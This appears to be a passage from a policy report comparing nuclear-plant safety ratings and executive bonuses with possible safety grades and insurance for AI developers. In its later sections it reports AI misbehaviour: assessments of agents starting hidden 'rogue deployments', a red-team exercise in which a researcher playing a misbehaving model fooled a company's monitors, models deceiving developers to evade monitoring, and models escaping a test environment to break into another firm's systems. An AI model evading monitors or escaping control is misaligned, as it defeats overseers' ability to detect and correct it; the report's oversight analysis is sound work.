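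Companies have a reason to base bonuses on an index rather than on INPO's grade. If they used the grade, they would normally have to tell shareholders how they had done, which would be awkward after a bad year. Owners are more willing to disclose good results. PSEG (2025), the New Jersey utility company, advertises in its slides that INPO has rated all its nuclear units "Exemplary".

### What the measure is worth to one executive

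PG&E's chief executive, Patricia Poppe, had a target bonus of $2.1 million in 2025. The nuclear indicator had a 5 percent weight, so $105,000 of that target depended on it.

| Result | Nuclear indicator | Earnings per share |
|---|---|---|
| Below threshold | $0 | $0 |
| Threshold | $52,500 | $210,000 |
| Target | $105,000 | $420,000 |
| Maximum | $210,000 | $840,000 |

Poppe's bonus would have been $52,500 smaller if Diablo Canyon had scored at the threshold of 95.0 instead of the target of 97.5. Earnings at their threshold, only two cents a share below target, would have reduced the bonus by $210,000. Both measures actually reached their maximum, and Poppe's whole bonus was $2,919,000.

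The $52,500 is about a third of one percent of Poppe's target pay for the year, roughly $15.4 million including salary and shares. *Utility Executive Compensation* (Kim, 2026), a report for an advocacy group critical of utilities, gives the actual total as $19.8 million. The performance shares in Poppe's package are not tied to any nuclear measure, but about $2.9 million of them at target depends on PG&E's returns to shareholders.

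Safety measures make up 60 percent of PG&E's annual bonus, so the low weight does not mean that the company ignores safety. The largest safety measure, at 25 percent, is the rate at which its equipment starts fires. A reactor accident is only one of several disasters the company could cause, and its plan also has to cover gas leaks, dams and injuries at work.

A single shutdown could still noticeably reduce an executive's bonus. In the earlier invented example, one faulty valve took about six points off a reactor's score. If this happened at one of Diablo Canyon's reactors and the other kept a perfect score, the average would be 97. PG&E's payouts rise in a straight line between the threshold and the target, so the indicator would pay 90 percent of its target amount, or $94,500. Poppe would receive $115,500 less than the indicator actually paid for 2025. That may be enough to make a chief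 executive ask about the valve, but it could also make them less pleased to hear that plant staff want to shut down for an inspection.

### Rewarding what can be measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this kind of problem in a 1991 paper on workers with more than one task. An employer can usually measure some tasks better than others. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest.

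Suppose a plant manager divides 40 hours a week between keeping the reactor running and looking for hidden faults. Neither task is much use without the other, so let the value of the work be the hours on one multiplied by the hours on the other. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. Thirty hours on output and ten on faults gives 300, and all 40 hours on output gives zero. A manager on a flat salary earns the same with any split, and so can choose the one the company wants. If the company adds even a small bonus for output alone, the manager earns the most by never looking for faults.

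Real managers also care about safety, their reputations and their licenses, so they would shift their effort much less than this. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that if the employer needs both tasks and the worker would do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the best contract can be a flat salary, even when the employer could measure one of the tasks well. They also suggest giving the two kinds of task to different people. For example, a nuclear plant could pay no output bonus to the people who decide whether to shut down for a repair.

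DTE's plan shows how large the temptation is. Suppose its engineers had found a badly vibrating pump in 2025, and managers had shut the reactor down the next morning. The table adds the lost output to DTE's actual result. It assumes the company measures losses against a full year at full power and would not have exempted this shutdown.

| Extra shutdown (invented) | Output lost in the year | Payout on the nuclear measure | Top executives' whole bonus, as a share of target |
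|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 200% | 169.9% |
| 1 day | 0.39% | 200% | 169.9% |
| 3 days | 0.94% | 96.5% | 159.5% |
| 5 days | 1.49% | 0% | 149.9% |

A one-day shutdown would have cost the executives nothing, because the plant had performed better than the maximum bonus required. A five-day shutdown would have cost them about 12 percent of their bonuses. An executive is unlikely to knowingly run a dangerous reactor to avoid that loss. The more realistic worry is that, when a pump is probably fine, the bonus gives executives one more reason to wait until the next refueling to deal with it.

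Earnings can create a similar temptation. PG&E says that it generally does not earn more by selling more electricity, because regulators set its rates, and that it must control costs to earn its permitted profit. Its executives therefore have less reason to keep a reactor running for revenue when its safety is in doubt, but more reason to cut maintenance spending.

PG&E's plan includes some protection against rewarding executives for safety after severe accidents. In 2025 the company counted four serious injuries, which met its target. But a contractor and a member of the public had died in accidents, and under the plan's rules either death was enough to reduce the serious-injury score to zero. As a result, Poppe's bonus was $210,000 lower than it would have been with a score at target, a difference as large as the most she could have earned from the nuclear indicator. The fire measure has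 a similar rule for the most destructive fires.

The published definition of the nuclear indicator has no such rule. The board's compensation committee can reduce any score to zero for safety reasons, but is not required to. PG&E also recognizes that measures can backfire, citing employees who avoid medical treatment to keep the number of reported injuries low. California's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety approved the design of the 2025 plan, but not until December 2025.

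Xcel's executives receive no annual bonus if earnings per share fall below the company's forecast range, however well they did on safety.

One clear advantage of an outside index is that a company's executives can't redefine it after a bad year. Kim describes how Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility unrelated to PG&E, lowered the threshold and target for its customer satisfaction measure in 2025. Its 2025 result would have missed the previous year's threshold but earned the chief executive a partial bonus. A company that uses INPO's index could still lower its threshold from 95 to 90, but shareholders could see the change.

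### The NRC's studies of output incentives

The NRC had to consider these problems long before the current bonus plans, because states were rewarding whole utilities for output. When a reactor stops, its owner must burn other fuel or buy electricity, and customers usually pay the extra cost. From the late 1970s, some state regulators made utilities pay part of this cost if their plants ran less than expected, and often let them keep some of the savings if the plants ran more.

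*Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Generation Facilities by State PUCs* (Saltzman, 1984), an internal NRC memorandum, described such schemes in eleven states. Under the scheme for Arkansas Power and Light's two reactors, the utility paid the full cost of replacing the lost electricity for the first 30 days of an unplanned outage and 10 percent of it after that.

Under this formula, keeping a reactor shut was fairly cheap once it had been shut for 30 days, but restarting it and having it fail again would start another 30 days at full cost. The utility therefore had a reason to extend a long outage. It could also gain by scheduling refueling in the summer, so that any delay would run into the fall, when replacement electricity cost less. The regulators did not want either response, though neither was obviously dangerous.

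The state penalties on Arkansas Power and Light were much larger than any executive's bonus. *Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Power Plants by State Regulators* (Martin, Baker and Olson, 1991), a study for the NRC, reports that the utility paid a penalty every year from 1980 to 1987, for a total of about $130 million, including $37 million in 1983. That year the state changed the penalty formula so that the full charge for a 30-day outage could apply only once in any 12 months, which removed most of the reason to delay a restart.

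Saltzman also summarized a 1983 study by the consulting firm S. M. Stoller for California's regulators. Stoller worried that an incentive scheme could encourage a utility to trade safety for output, especially where NRC rules did not specify exactly what operators should do. The firm found no sign that this had happened in other states. But it advised regulators to avoid periods as short as six months and sharp thresholds, where a small change in output has a large financial effect. It also suggested covering several plants with one formula, so that less money would depend on a decision at any one of them.

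By the time of Martin, Baker and Olson's study, incentive schemes covered 60 reactors in 16 states. Most utilities said the schemes had not appreciably changed how they managed their plants. The NRC believed the effect on safety was small but had not analyzed it in detail. The evidence is weak because it came mostly from telephone interviews with the utilities and their state regulators, and a utility that had postponed a repair to earn a reward would have been unlikely to mention it.

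The study gives reasons to expect both harmful and helpful effects. A utility might postpone maintenance or rush a refueling to meet its target. Or it might fix recurring faults sooner, since a neglected plant breaks down more often and eventually earns less. At one utility, an incentive scheme led managers to give preventive maintenance a higher priority and a larger budget.

In October 1990 the NRC published a draft policy that repeated Stoller's warnings about sharp thresholds and short periods. The NRC objected to any scheme that would encourage a utility to run a plant with possible safety problems, or to restart one before it was ready, just to reach a target.

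By this standard, PG&E's and Xcel's plans are better designed than DTE's because they use longer periods, but PG&E's still has a sharp threshold. If Diablo Canyon's score fell from 95.0 to 94.9, Poppe would lose $52,500, the same amount as for a drop from 97.5 to 95.0.

The NRC opposed tying money to the grades it then gave each plant. In 1987 New York's regulators proposed a scheme to reward safety directly, based partly on those grades, but later withdrew it. A 1989 settlement over the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts included the grades, along with output and five other indicators. The NRC feared that utilities would argue about the number and neglect the problems behind it, and that employees would stop telling inspectors about problems if an honest answer could cost their company money. A large penalty could also take money away from repairs.

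The same objections apply to tying executives' pay to INPO's plant rating. The objection about openness is probably stronger there, since INPO defends its secrecy as necessary for frankness. If every step from 1 to 5 changed the chief executive's pay, employees would have a reason to say less, and evaluators on loan from other utilities would have a reason to be lenient. NEIL's surcharge mostly avoids this problem because it applies only to plants rated 5. Xcel's adjustment for NRC results could create some of the pressure that the NRC feared, although the agency now relies more on fixed rules than it did in 1990.

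### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water.

The corrosion had gone on for years, and there were signs of it. Boric acid had built up on the lid, and rust particles kept clogging the filters of the plant's radiation monitors. Employees changed the filters more often, but managers did not find out where the rust came from. They had also repeatedly postponed cutting openings in the structure around the lid that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean.

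In August 2001 the NRC, worried by cracked nozzles at similar plants, asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refueled Davis-Besse in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the staff had allowed this largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy.

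In August 2002, FirstEnergy published its own investigation. The company blamed managers for focusing on production and doing only the minimum that regulations required, and found that its incentive pay rewarded production more than safety at senior levels. This is the clearest known case of a nuclear operator criticizing its own bonuses after a serious safety failure. But it doesn't show that the bonuses caused the failure, because managers would have felt pressure to keep the plant running even without bonuses. The inspector general's finding suggests that concern about the cost of a shutdown affected even the regulator's staff, who had no bonus at stake.

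The plant stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy replaced the lid and many of the managers, and gave safety more weight in its incentive pay. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a criminal case, and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The lost output cost far more than these penalties, since a 1,000-megawatt reactor idle for two years loses about $630 million on the earlier assumptions about prices and costs.

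### Whether an INPO measure would have helped

INPO's performance index would probably not have made Davis-Besse's managers act sooner. None of the ten indicators in OPG's version measures the condition of the reactor vessel's lid. Cleaning and inspecting the lid properly would have exposed workers to more radiation and could have lengthened the refueling outage, both of which can lower the score. Until the plant had to shut down, a bonus based on the index could have rewarded the managers for putting off the work.

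INPO's plant rating had a better chance of catching the problem, because evaluators look at how managers deal with recurring problems and could have asked why the filters kept clogging. It is unclear what INPO had concluded about Davis-Besse before 2002, but its reviews did not lead the company to find the leak in time. INPO later gave safety culture a larger place in its standards, which suggests it thought its earlier evaluations had paid too little attention to safety culture. If INPO had given the plant a good grade, a bonus based on that grade would have made matters slightly worse. Adjusting bonuses for the NRC's results, as Xcel does, would not have helped either, because the NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer.

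A clawback, which lets a company take back pay it has already awarded, would fit this kind of failure better, because the damage grew for years while executives collected their bonuses. Many companies have one. DTE's applies only if the company has to correct its financial accounts, while PG&E and Xcel can also recover pay for misconduct. A board with rules like PG&E's or Xcel's might have recovered money from an executive who deliberately misled the NRC, but it would have had trouble recovering money from one who merely tolerated the rust.

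A bonus could also depend on whether managers do the work they are tempted to postpone. A company could count overdue inspections and repairs of safety equipment, or use INPO's own count of problems that reappear from one evaluation to the next. At Davis-Besse, the uncleaned lid and the postponed openings would have counted against the managers every year. The managers could still have tried to lower the count by declaring the lid clean or canceling the postponed work. Someone whose pay did not depend on the count would therefore have had to check it at the plant.

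## What could serve as a safety rating for AI developers

NEIL could write a grade of 5 into its policies because INPO was already grading plants. An insurer or compensation committee that wanted to do the same with AI developers would first need someone to grade them, and the grades would have to be reliable enough to base insurance terms or executive pay on.

INPO's record suggests five requirements for a safety rating. Assessors must be able to see inside the company. A grade must mean the same thing from one assessment to the next. The companies must be similar enough to compare. Assessors must be free to give a bad grade without losing their access or income. And companies with bad grades must be more likely to cause harm, because otherwise the financial incentives would reward good grades rather than safety.

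INPO has the access it needs to rate plants, and the plants are easy to compare because many US reactors share a few common designs. Its scale is less reliable because INPO keeps raising the standard. INPO can be harsh, as it was with Peach Bottom, but it may hesitate to give a 5, the worst grade. The link between grades and harm is the hardest to establish. NEI's study tied better operation to a lower risk of core damage, but it did not test INPO's grades, and serious accidents are too rare to show directly whether the grades predict them.

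AI catastrophes are also too rare to test a rating against. Researchers could use smaller incidents if they knew which companies had them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. One example is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. But the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the state's annual summary must be anonymized. An insurer checking a rating against incidents would have to get the reports from the developers.

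### Grades from public information

The closest thing to a public grade is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts, most of them professors, graded nine developers from A+ to F in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They looked at 37 indicators and decided for themselves how much each should count. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas.

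The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous winter. A C is worth 2.0 points and a C+ is worth 2.3.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
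| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The top three scores barely moved, so the scale looks fairly stable, but OpenAI lost its C+ over a difference of 0.03 points. If four experts graded an area and one of them lowered a company's grade by a single step, the company's overall score would fall by about 0.01. OpenAI missed the C+ by 0.02, so two such changes could have lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. A contract that charged more for a C than for a C+ would depend partly on how one or two experts happened to grade, so it would be better to use the score itself or to penalize only an F.

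The bigger problem is that the experts relied on public material and a 35-question survey, which only five of the nine companies answered. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it, and that it has trouble distinguishing a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. xAI's score fell by almost half in this edition, which could be partly because it didn't answer the survey, as it had for earlier editions.

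A company could also raise its score by publishing more. Z.ai has a D for information sharing. If it earned a B there by releasing more documents and signing more voluntary codes, its overall score would rise from 0.88 to about 1.2, even if it ran its models as before. The indicators in that area include whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. An insurer would struggle to justify a higher premium on those grounds.

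The non-profit SaferAI publishes narrower ratings, which cover the safety frameworks in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent. SaferAI last updated its public ratings in July 2026.

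SaferAI's method is easier to check than the experts' grades because the paper gives a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores. But a high score shows only that a company has made good promises, which it could still break. Tying money to the score could also conflict with the incentives that state law creates. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to keep the framework vague. SaferAI gives higher scores for specific commitments, so a company that tried to raise its score would risk more fines.

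### Assessments from inside the companies

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, has had much better access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

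METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR did not grade the companies and deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them, so an insurer could not use the public report to charge one more than another.

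METR acknowledges that any company could leave the exercise without METR announcing it, and could remove non-public information about itself from the report. It also says that, to maintain good relationships with the companies, it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider very relevant. INPO also depends on its members, but a utility that left INPO would attract a lot of attention.

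METR does not depend on the companies for its income. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. METR lists a second exercise for August to October 2026.

Two later reviews of parts of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its own models show how much an assessor's independence depends on the terms it agrees to. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not, and it removed nothing.

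Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could tell readers about any removals. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is the clearest example so far of an assessor with inside access publicly disagreeing with a developer, though METR could not attach a penalty to its conclusion.

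### The industry's own body and a standard for agents

The Frontier Model Forum most resembles INPO in structure, because the leading developers founded it. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) compares it with industry bodies in aviation and nuclear power and argues that such voluntary groups can make AI safer. But the Forum is not known to inspect or grade its members. According to Stelling and colleagues, it has described what safety frameworks have in common without scoring them.

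Creating an equivalent of INPO for AI developers would be difficult. Many utilities serve separate territories and lose little by lending their specialists to one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and few would let a competitor's engineer spend two weeks studying their unreleased models.

The AIUC-1 standard applies to AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that wants to give insurers the standards, audits and risk models they need to price AI risks. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe how this could work for smaller vendors, who need insurance to win business customers and must have certain safeguards to get it. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC. Dattani also sits on METR's board, a connection insurers would want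 to know about if they started to rely on METR's findings.

A bank could use a standard like this to judge whether a customer service agent is likely to leak account details, but it would learn much less about the company that trained the underlying model. Thousands of agents using the same model could meet the standard while the model's developer struggled to control a stronger, unreleased model.

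### The Illinois audits

From 2028, an Illinois act will require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year and give it inside access. The auditor will assess the developer's internal controls and report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on safety frameworks, which include following its own framework. Similar laws in California and New York don't require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

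The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs. For security, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on site, much as NRC inspectors read INPO's evaluations at the plant, and can forbid notes. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the audit rules don't stop it from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

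The result will be closer to a pass or fail than to a grade. If every developer passes, an insurer will learn as little from the results as it now does from the NRC's public assessments, which put almost every plant in the best category. A developer could also pass by promising little, because the act lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

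The auditor's list of material deviations would be more useful to an insurer than the overall result. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but can remove trade secrets and security details, and even state officials may receive only the edited version. The developer has to keep a copy of the full report, so an insurer could ask for it as a condition of coverage.

There may be too few qualified auditors at first. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the AI safety field has about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

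### How long a grade would stay valid

A nuclear plant runs the same reactor in much the same way for decades, so last year's grade still applies to the same machine, even if the plant's managers have become better or worse. An AI developer may be running a much more capable model within months of being graded, possibly with new safeguards and new ways to cause harm.

METR's assessments show how quickly a judgment can go out of date. METR examined the four companies from mid-February to mid-March 2026. When it published its report in May, it already expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months. Its review of the models Anthropic had on July 15 came out almost four months later, on November 5, and METR evaluated another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, in between. Reassessment is also getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving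 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure as those abilities improve.

Suppose a developer starts using a stronger model every four months, and assessors begin work on each one as soon as it arrives. The table shows the share of time that the latest grade would describe the model the developer was using. All the figures are invented.

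| How often assessors visit | Grade takes two months | Grade takes half a month |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 17% | 29% |
| After every new model | 50% | 88% |

If assessors visit once a year and take two months to report, the grade arrives in the third month and is out of date by the end of the fourth, so it is current for only two months of the year. Faster reports would help, but assessing every new model would help more.

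An old grade can still be useful after a new model comes out, so the example is too pessimistic. If assessors find that a company investigates its mistakes and lets its safety staff delay a release, that finding should apply to later models too. But companies can also change their policies quickly. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits.

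A fixed period such as INPO's two years would therefore be too long. A more practical rule would keep a grade valid for up to a year, but end it early if the company started using a much stronger model, weakened its safety framework or had a serious incident. Some of this would be easy to monitor in Illinois, where developers will have to publish and explain any important change to their framework within 30 days. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Similarly, INPO now monitors nuclear plants' operating data between visits.

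### Whether to rate a model, a release or a company

A model is the easiest of these to define, but its danger depends on the safeguards around it. The same model could be fairly safe behind filters that block requests for help with weapons, but dangerous if someone stole it and removed the filters.

A release includes the model, its safeguards and the rules about who can use it, so it is closer to the product that customers buy. Illinois will require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each release. But a rating that started at release would miss some of the most serious risks, which arise before any release, when a developer uses its strongest model internally to write code or do research.

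For this reason, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for addressing risks from misaligned AI than assessing one model at its public launch. A company grade can also cover how well the developer protects its models from theft and whether managers listen to safety staff.

The nuclear industry offers some support for this. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research that found insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they govern themselves, not only by whether they meet the legal minimum.

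A company grade would be less useful for insuring one product, because a careful developer can still release a badly protected model. The Future of Life Institute's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). It would be most sensible to grade the company and check each major release separately. INPO similarly grades each plant and also evaluates the headquarters of utilities that own several.

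### Public grades or confidential ones

Companies can't prevent a public grade based on outside information, which is an advantage. DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey and still received an F. The institute hopes that public comparisons will create reputational pressure to offset the pressure to put profits ahead of safety. Customers, investors and job applicants can use a public grade, and critics can challenge it.

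Confidential assessors can find problems that no company would put in a public document. In one exercise, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. METR added that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. An insurer would learn more from this one test than from most of the 37 public indicators, but publishing every detail could help an attacker.

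Companies also need to trust an assessor with their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. INPO's argument that employees speak more frankly in private may apply to AI developers too, although there is little evidence for it even at nuclear plants.

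The main weakness of voluntary inside access is that the companies with the most to hide can refuse it. METR's first exercise covered the four companies that scored highest in the summer 2026 index and none of the five that scored lowest.

An insurer could partly solve this problem by asking for a grade before it offers coverage. The detailed report could stay private, as INPO's does, while the developer showed the grade to its insurer and its board. A developer that refused to provide a grade would pay the same premium as one with the worst grade. To fill this role, METR would have to start giving grades that allow comparisons between companies. Companies would also have to agree before an assessment began that they could not withdraw once they saw its likely result.

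## Whether insurers could discipline AI developers

The argument that insurers could make AI developers more careful has four premises:

- Developers will need insurance.
- Insurers can tell safer developers from riskier ones.
- Insurers will give the safer developers better terms.
- The difference in terms will be large enough to change how developers behave.

The nuclear industry meets only some of these conditions. Federal rules make operators buy insurance, and insurers can inspect plants and use INPO's work to compare them. But NEIL is not known to give discounts for good INPO grades, and even a doubled premium would cost an operator less than one simple shutdown. AI developers don't have to buy insurance, and their insurers know much less about what they are insuring.

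### What AI developers can buy

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper by Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the most concrete figure for any leading developer. By comparison, ANI sells $500 million of liability insurance to each US nuclear site.

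Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's limit, to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, as Sellers reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). In its IPO filing, Anthropic also warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay. There may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover such losses, according to Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

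Insurers hold back partly because so many businesses use the same few models that one defect could lead to thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's insurance, says insurers cannot afford a single mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Ordinary business insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies. Most current policies don't mention it, so a court may have to decide whether they cover it. More than 60 insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI losses. CSIS reports that the regulators approved over 80 percent of such requests. W.R. Berkley's version excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover for a lawsuit because the person suing alleged that it used AI.

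An insurer with permission to exclude AI might not do so, and AIG says it has no current plans to. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a split market with no clear standard. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI becoming uninsurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks.

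A few specialists already sell AI insurance. Munich Re pays if a customer's AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla covers false or inaccurate output and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, offers up to $50 million in coverage. Testudo insures larger businesses against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. These amounts could help a company that sells a customer service agent, but they are far smaller than a frontier developer's possible losses.

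Large technology companies can also insure themselves through a captive, an insurer they own. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered doing so. A captive has tax and accounting advantages, but it would have little power to discipline its owner, because if it charged more for a dangerous model, the money would only move from one part of the company to another.

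### Whether developers need insurance

OpenAI and Anthropic have become two of the world's leading AI companies with far less insurance than they might need. CSIS argues that for many American businesses, being unable to insure an activity is almost the same as a ban on it. That may be true of a hospital or a bank that wants to use AI, but it is much less true of the companies that train the models.

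Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a company paid $2 million a year for a model that caused it $50 million of losses, it could recover at most $2 million, unless the claim fell under an exception, such as the one for intellectual property.

A contract like this doesn't limit claims from outsiders, but outsiders may struggle to make one. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for $100 million worth of computing power for the community's defenses. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its analysis.

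A developer that doesn't expect to pay for such harm has little reason to insure against it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, argues more generally that insurance probably won't work without liability.

Even a developer that was clearly liable might not need insurance. Trout estimates that any company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage across all its policies. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves. Trout thought in 2025 that most AI start-ups couldn't, but that Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors.

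Much larger losses could bankrupt any developer, with or without insurance. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, a worse one costs it nothing more, so the threat of damages no longer deters it. The article proposes punitive damages to address uninsurable risks.

Insurers may therefore be unable to cover any losses that the richest developers couldn't pay themselves. Trout accepts that insurance would do little to help when large developers can't pay. The stronger reasons for insurance in Trout's account are that developers are racing for customers, founders tend to be overconfident, and one company's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation. An insurer with its own money at risk might take rare disasters more seriously than the developer does. Society might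 want developers to have insurance for these reasons, but they don't give a developer much reason to buy it.

### What happened with cyber insurance

In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. The market grew, but insurers did little to make computer systems more secure, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

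Cyber insurers had trouble telling careful companies from careless ones. Companies hid many attacks, and attackers changed their methods, so one year's losses were a poor guide to the next year's. A sudden rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. They mostly sent customers a long questionnaire rather than testing their systems. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts.

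Most insurers then based their prices on a company's revenue and industry. Two retailers with $1 billion each in revenue could pay the same premium even if one spent $5 million more on security. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to work the same way, because an AI system's safety is even harder to judge than a company's security. They want governments to require audits, tests and reports of harm instead.

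Insurers sometimes made matters worse. After an attack, some provided lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This reduced the chance of losing a lawsuit but made it harder for the company to learn how the attackers got in. Insurers also reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks.

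In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have started to solve these problems. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some defenses that every customer must have. AI insurers could likewise test models by trying to make them misbehave, and refuse to cover a developer that lacked basic safeguards. Trout points out that such tests are much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant for an accident.

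This is a good answer for AI products already on sale. It is less convincing for frontier developers' most dangerous work, because they use unreleased models internally and an insurer can't test a model it can't access. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and worn-out benchmarks had left insurers unable to evaluate frontier models. METR has had the necessary access, but it doesn't grade the companies.

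Past claims will not help much either. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits that offers a first record of losses. An insurer could use this record to estimate the cost of the next copyright case, but not the chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon.

Trout's second answer doesn't require insurers to tell careful developers from careless ones. Even a premium based only on size rises when a developer runs more models for more customers. If doubling its operations also doubled its premium, a developer would have some reason to grow more slowly. This could reduce the total risk from AI, but a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one of the same size.

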